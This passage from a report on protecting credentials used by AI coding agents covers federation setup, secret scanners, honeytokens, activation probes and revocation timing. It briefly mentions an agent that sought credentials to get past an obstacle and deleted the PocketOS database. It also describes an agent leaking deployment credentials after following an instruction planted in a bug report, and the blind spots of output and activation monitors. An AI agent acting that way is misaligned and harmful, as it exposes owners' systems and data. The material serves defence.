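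Federation also needs careful setup, because mistakes can go unnoticed. If an old Anthropic API key is still in the environment, Anthropic's client software uses it instead of federation. The job still runs, so the developer may believe it uses temporary tokens when it is using the permanent key. Codex does the opposite and uses federation whenever either of its two federation variables is present. Anthropic advises checking which credential is in use, removing the old key everywhere, and then deleting it in the account settings.

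The rules can be too broad. GitHub tells administrators to set at least one condition so that untrusted repositories can't request access to the administrators' cloud resources. Most rules check the subject, a claim that combines the repository with some context about the job. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions*, the subject ends in the branch name when someone pushes to a branch, and in "pull_request" when the job examines a proposed change. A rule that accepts every subject from a repository would therefore give a job that tests a proposed change the same access as a job that deploys finished code.

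Until recently, the subject contained only names, so if an organisation gave up its name on GitHub, a stranger could register it, recreate the repository and match the old rule. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, the subject also includes permanent ID numbers. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners switch to the new one, or rename or transfer the repository.

A rule that accepts only one branch can still admit an agent that reads strangers' text. GitHub puts the branch name in the token's subject unless the job is triggered by a pull request or uses a named deployment environment. A workflow that answers bug reports normally runs on the main branch, so its subject matches that of a job that deploys from there. If the rule checks only the subject and the bug-report workflow is allowed to request identity tokens, an agent following an instruction planted in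 a bug report could obtain the deployment credentials. The administrator can prevent this by also checking which workflow file is running, or by requiring a named environment that only the deployment job uses.

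## Detecting leaks and revoking keys

An agent tricked by a planted bug report into leaking deployment credentials may still finish its job normally, so nothing looks wrong. The owner then has to detect the leak some other way and revoke the credentials before a thief does much with them.

### What scanners look for

Secret scanners search commits, logs and command output for text that looks like a credential. They combine up to three tests:

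1. Pattern matching. Many providers give their keys a fixed form. Stripe's live payment keys, for instance, start with "sk_live".
2. Entropy, a measure of how random a string looks. If a fraction pᵢ of its characters are symbol i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per character. The word "password" scores 2.75, and a random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols scores about 4.8.
3. A live validity check. The scanner sends the provider a harmless request with the key, such as asking AWS which account it belongs to, and sees whether the provider accepts it.

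The first two tests produce many false alarms. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, ran the scanner TruffleHog over about ten million websites and found roughly two million candidate keys for 14 services, of which only 1,748 worked. Most of the false alarms came from a pattern for GitHub tokens that matches any 40 hexadecimal digits, including session IDs and file fingerprints in that form. About one in 16,000 of those candidates was a working token. Telegram's format is much more distinctive, and 186 of 219 candidates worked.

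A validity check solves this problem only where there is a service to query. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a vendor's report, finds that 46% of critical leaked secrets have no such check. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular providers and general ones for private keys and database addresses. GitHub also uses an AI model to look for passwords, but it offers no validity checks for passwords or the general patterns. If the developer with the failing test committed DATABASE_URL, GitHub would probably recognise a database address, but it couldn't check whether the password in it still worked.

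Encoding hides keys from pattern matching. GitHub began detecting base64 versions of some providers' keys only in October 2025 (GitHub, *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more*, 2025). Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the same key can be encoded in three different ways, depending on where it starts in a longer text. Of the working keys that Demir and colleagues found, 67% were in plain text, 18% in Unicode escapes and 15% in base64. Their tool could miss keys that were encrypted or split into pieces, so the true share in plain text is probably lower.

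A language model can also use the surrounding text to recognise a password that fits no pattern. In a test on 194 known credentials in web applications, *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that the scanner SecretSifter found 151 and Claude Opus found 166. The paper treats the model as a reference for the correct answers, which may favour it. Even so, it missed 28. (On the Claude Code approval files, Apiiro's two conventional scanners together missed about a fifth.)

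GitHub's push protection can prevent a leak by blocking a commit before it becomes public, whereas a scanner that finds a key after publication can only alert the owner that it needs replacing. Push protection covers only the most recent versions of each token format, because older versions cause more false alarms.

### Redacting output and logs

Redaction uses similar tests to overwrite a secret before a program displays or stores it. Vaughan's *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth* reports that, since version 0.147, Codex has removed secrets and complete bearer tokens from displayed commands and replayed conversations. This helps when developers share or record their sessions.

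Redaction works only if every part of the agent program that handles the text keeps the secret redacted. In Codex version 0.144.1, a developer's own script could block a command and redact the secret in it, but Codex then attached the original command to the refusal message, which displayed the secret.

For logs, Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and signed links, which grant access to whoever opens them. They would keep the name of the connector, the policy decision and an identifier that links related events. An investigator can then work out what the agent did with a key without the key itself appearing in the log.

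Redaction works best when the program knows the exact value to remove, as it does for its own model key. Hostile code can still reverse the key's characters before printing them, or send it over the network without printing anything.

### Fake keys that raise an alarm

A honeytoken is a fake credential with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to work by Spitzner, who also included fake accounts, files and database records, and to Juels and Rivest's "honeywords", decoy passwords that expose someone who has stolen and cracked a password database.

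An AWS honeytoken is typically a real key to an empty account. The developer leaves it where a thief would look, such as a .env file, a shell profile or the cloud credentials folder. When someone tries the key, AWS records the attempt and a monitoring service sends an alert. If each location has its own honeytoken, the alert also shows which one the thief read.

The agent program can also search the agent's output for the fake value, which catches a leak before anyone tries the key. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts unique strings in .env and settings files, then searches nine output channels for them. Each string starts with "CANARY", so the paper's claim that an agent can't tell the strings from real credentials by their appearance seems doubtful. A production honeytoken would need to look more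 like a real credential.

An alarm proves that someone used the key, but not that they meant harm. An author at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS honeytokens on GitHub and got so many alerts within minutes that they turned them off. Almost all the attempts to use the keys came from one company. An agent could also set off an alarm without an attacker's involvement if it went looking for credentials to get past an obstacle, as the agent that deleted the PocketOS database did. The owner would presumably want to know about that too.

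### The thief who takes the real key

Honeytokens work only if the thief picks one up. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula. If the agent's context contains m real keys and k honeytokens, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked honeytoken. With three real keys and a perfect detector, three honeytokens give a 50% chance of detection, nine give 75%, and 27 give 90%.

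A thief who copies every key and tries them in random order will eventually use a honeytoken, a fake key that triggers an alarm when used. If there are m real keys and k honeytokens, the first key the thief tries is a honeytoken with probability k / (m + k). With three of each, the thief uses a real key before triggering the alarm half the time.

The formula doesn't hold if the attacker can tell which key is real. A malicious package can get the GitHub token by reading the variable GITHUB_TOKEN and ignoring everything else. Such clues are hard to avoid in a coding project because the source code names the variables it uses, though Chauhan and Revankar treat them as a deployment error.

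Honeytokens fit well with key isolation. If a proxy holds all the real keys, every usable-looking key in the sandbox is a fake. But code that misuses a real key through the proxy never touches a honeytoken, so it raises no alarm.

To make honeytokens convincing, Chauhan and Revankar generate them with a statistical model of which characters follow one another in real keys of each format. They add random noise to the model so that no single real key influences it much. In a small set of scenarios, their detector found every leaked honeytoken without a false alarm. Vaughan cites this result when suggesting honeytokens for Codex. On Chauhan and Revankar's broader set of attacks, however, searching the output for planted keys caught only 30%.

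There is also little evidence on how much honeytokens add to other defences. *Optional Traps* (2026), which studies AI agents that encounter decoy credentials, notes that few studies compare a system that uses deception with an equally hardened one that doesn't.

### Reading the model's activations

Chauhan and Revankar also tried to detect theft before the model writes anything. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. A probe is a small program trained to recognise something from those numbers, in this case an attempt to get at a credential:

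1. The probe records activations in the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt. It ignores those at the key itself, because these models process text in order and a request that comes after the key can't affect them.
2. For each layer, it measures how far the activations are from those for 500 ordinary prompts. The distance is essentially √(Σ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²), where zⱼ is the jth number the probe recorded, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation on the ordinary prompts.
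3. A small neural network combines the distances into one score. If the score is too high, the system stops the model before it answers.

On the open model Qwen-2.5 7B, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.998, meaning it scored a random attack above a random ordinary prompt 99.8% of the time. Searching the output for the key achieved an AUROC of 0.73. The probe also worked when the attacker asked for the key in encoded form, as expected, since it runs before the model encodes anything.

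The researchers then compared several defences on a mixture of public prompt-injection tests:

| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the output for planted keys | 30% | 0% |
| Filtering the output | 55% | 8% |
| Filtering the input | 60% | 15% |
| The researchers' system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| The probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| The full system | 94% | 1.8% |

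A false alarm rate of 1.5% is low for a laboratory test but could be a nuisance in practice. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 15 false alarms for each real one, and the people responding might soon start ignoring the alarms.

The larger problem for coding agents is that the study excluded credentials in tool calls, which is how these agents do most of their work. The researchers call this "a severe structural blind spot". The probe also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses Claude or GPT through an API can't install one, although the provider could. And the probe can't detect a malicious package that reads the .env file from a subprocess, because the model isn't involved.

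A third part of the system tracks slow leaks, in which the model reveals a key a little at a time. It estimates how much each answer reveals and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a limit. In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, it caught 90% of the leaks, after nine turns on average, and blocked no harmless conversation. LlamaGuard, a model that checks each turn separately, caught 12%. Most of the missed attacks ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also start a new conversation to reset the count. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. Nobody has tested the method against something like the forty downloads, where the leak is in the choice of tool calls.

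### Revoke first

Once there is a credible sign of a leak, speed matters more than certainty. GitHub advises treating a threat as real if a quick check can't rule it out. A sensible response has four steps:

1. Revoke the key. Anyone who has the text of a GitHub personal access token can revoke it through GitHub's API, so an automatic scanner can do this without waiting for the owner.
2. Issue a replacement, preferably with fewer permissions. If the malicious package is still in the sandbox, the developer has to remove it first, or it can read the new key or misuse it through the proxy.
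3. Review what the old key did, and what it could have done. The owner should save the logs before cleaning anything up.
4. Remove the remaining copies from files, logs and the repository's history.

The SANS author recommends creating the new key before deactivating the old one. This order avoids an outage, so it is better for routine replacements. If the key is already public, however, a short outage usually does less harm than leaving the key active.

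A revoked key can keep working for several minutes. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Joe Leon of the security company Aikido describes ten trials in which he deleted a Google API key and kept sending requests. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, and earlier research found a delay of four seconds for AWS keys. Google first declined to fix the problem but reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon suggests allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and monitoring the key's use during that time.

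A thief may also have created other ways in. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes attackers who used a stolen AWS key to start a session that kept working after the key was deactivated. To block that session, the owner has to attach a deny-all policy to the compromised user. On GitHub, the review should cover new deploy keys, webhooks, authorised apps and changed workflow files.

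Owners often don't know what a leaked key permits. *Keys on Doormats* describes a developer of radio transmitter firmware who told the researchers that an exposed GitHub token could only read public repositories. The developer then checked and found that the token had full access, including to the firmware that many drone and toy manufacturers use.

Many people remove the exposed copy of a key but don't revoke the key. Demir and colleagues notified the owners of the exposed keys they found. Two weeks later, the owners had removed half of the exposed copies, but only 26% of the keys had stopped working. GitGuardian warns that removal isn't enough, because old versions and forks still contain the key.

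### Minutes to try, years to revoke

Thieves can try an exposed key almost at once. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports on AWS honeytokens left on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, someone used a key within about 105 seconds of reading it, and in a seventh it took 37 minutes. Some keys were used from machines that had never contacted the server, so the thieves must have passed them on. These are only seven cases over five days, on a server that automated tools were already searching.

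Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, a vendor's experiment, found a slower average of 17 minutes between a key's leak and the first attempt to use it, and the fastest attempt came after nine minutes. These times are measured from the leak rather than from when a thief read the key, which may explain much of the difference.

Owners respond far more slowly. *Keys on Doormats* found that keys stayed on public websites for 12 months on average. GitGuardian, a vendor, reports that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in public repositories in 2022 still worked four years later.

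Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that in August 2026, 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked. All of them had worked when the company first found them over the previous four years, so the figure excludes keys revoked before they were found. The median working key was five years old, counted from its creation rather than from the leak. Many of the working keys opened abandoned accounts, with median spending of three cents a month, but 768 gave full control of a company's account.

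Detection alone did not get these keys revoked. AWS had detected 929 of them and restricted what they could do, but they still worked, and at least 112 had been in that state for about three years or longer. GitGuardian suggests teams avoid replacing keys because they fear breaking something in production. Keys that expire automatically stop working even if a team is afraid to revoke them.

### When an alarm comes in time

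Detection limits the damage only if the alarm, the decision to act and the revocation together take less time than the thief needs. The published timings, though from different settings, give a rough idea of the race:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A thief tries an AWS key after reading it (CyberDesserts) | Under 2 minutes in six of seven cases |
| AWS delivers its audit log (CyberDesserts) | Usually 5 to 15 minutes |
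| The owner revokes a key by hand (GitGuardian's estimate) | About 3 minutes |
| A deleted Google API key stops working (Leon) | 8 to 23 minutes |

An owner who relies on AWS's audit log would therefore need at least eight minutes to stop a thief, even if someone read the alert immediately. That delay may be too long. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes a November 2025 attack in which an intruder found credentials in public storage and gained full administrator access within eight minutes.

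A honeytoken alarm can be faster. In CyberDesserts' first case, the alert went out no more than about 20 seconds after the thief first used the key. If the alarm automatically revoked every real AWS key stored in the same place, those keys could stop working within half a minute. But every false alarm would then cause an outage, so automatic revocation makes most sense for keys that the owner can also replace automatically.

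cloudmagazin (2026) calls the eight-minute intrusion an outlier and reports that attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network in 2025. This figure covers all kinds of intrusion, not only those using stolen keys, but it suggests that an alarm within an hour is often still useful. Such an alarm can stop a thief who is copying a large customer table, running up a bill or returning week after week.

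An alarm that comes after a sudden deletion like the one at PocketOS, or after a stranger has downloaded private files, can only show what happened and what needs repair. With the developer's model key, the likely harm is a growing bill, so a spending alert is cheap and could arrive in time to limit the charges. Truffle Security could read the budget settings of 2,754 accounts, and 262 of them had a spending alert.
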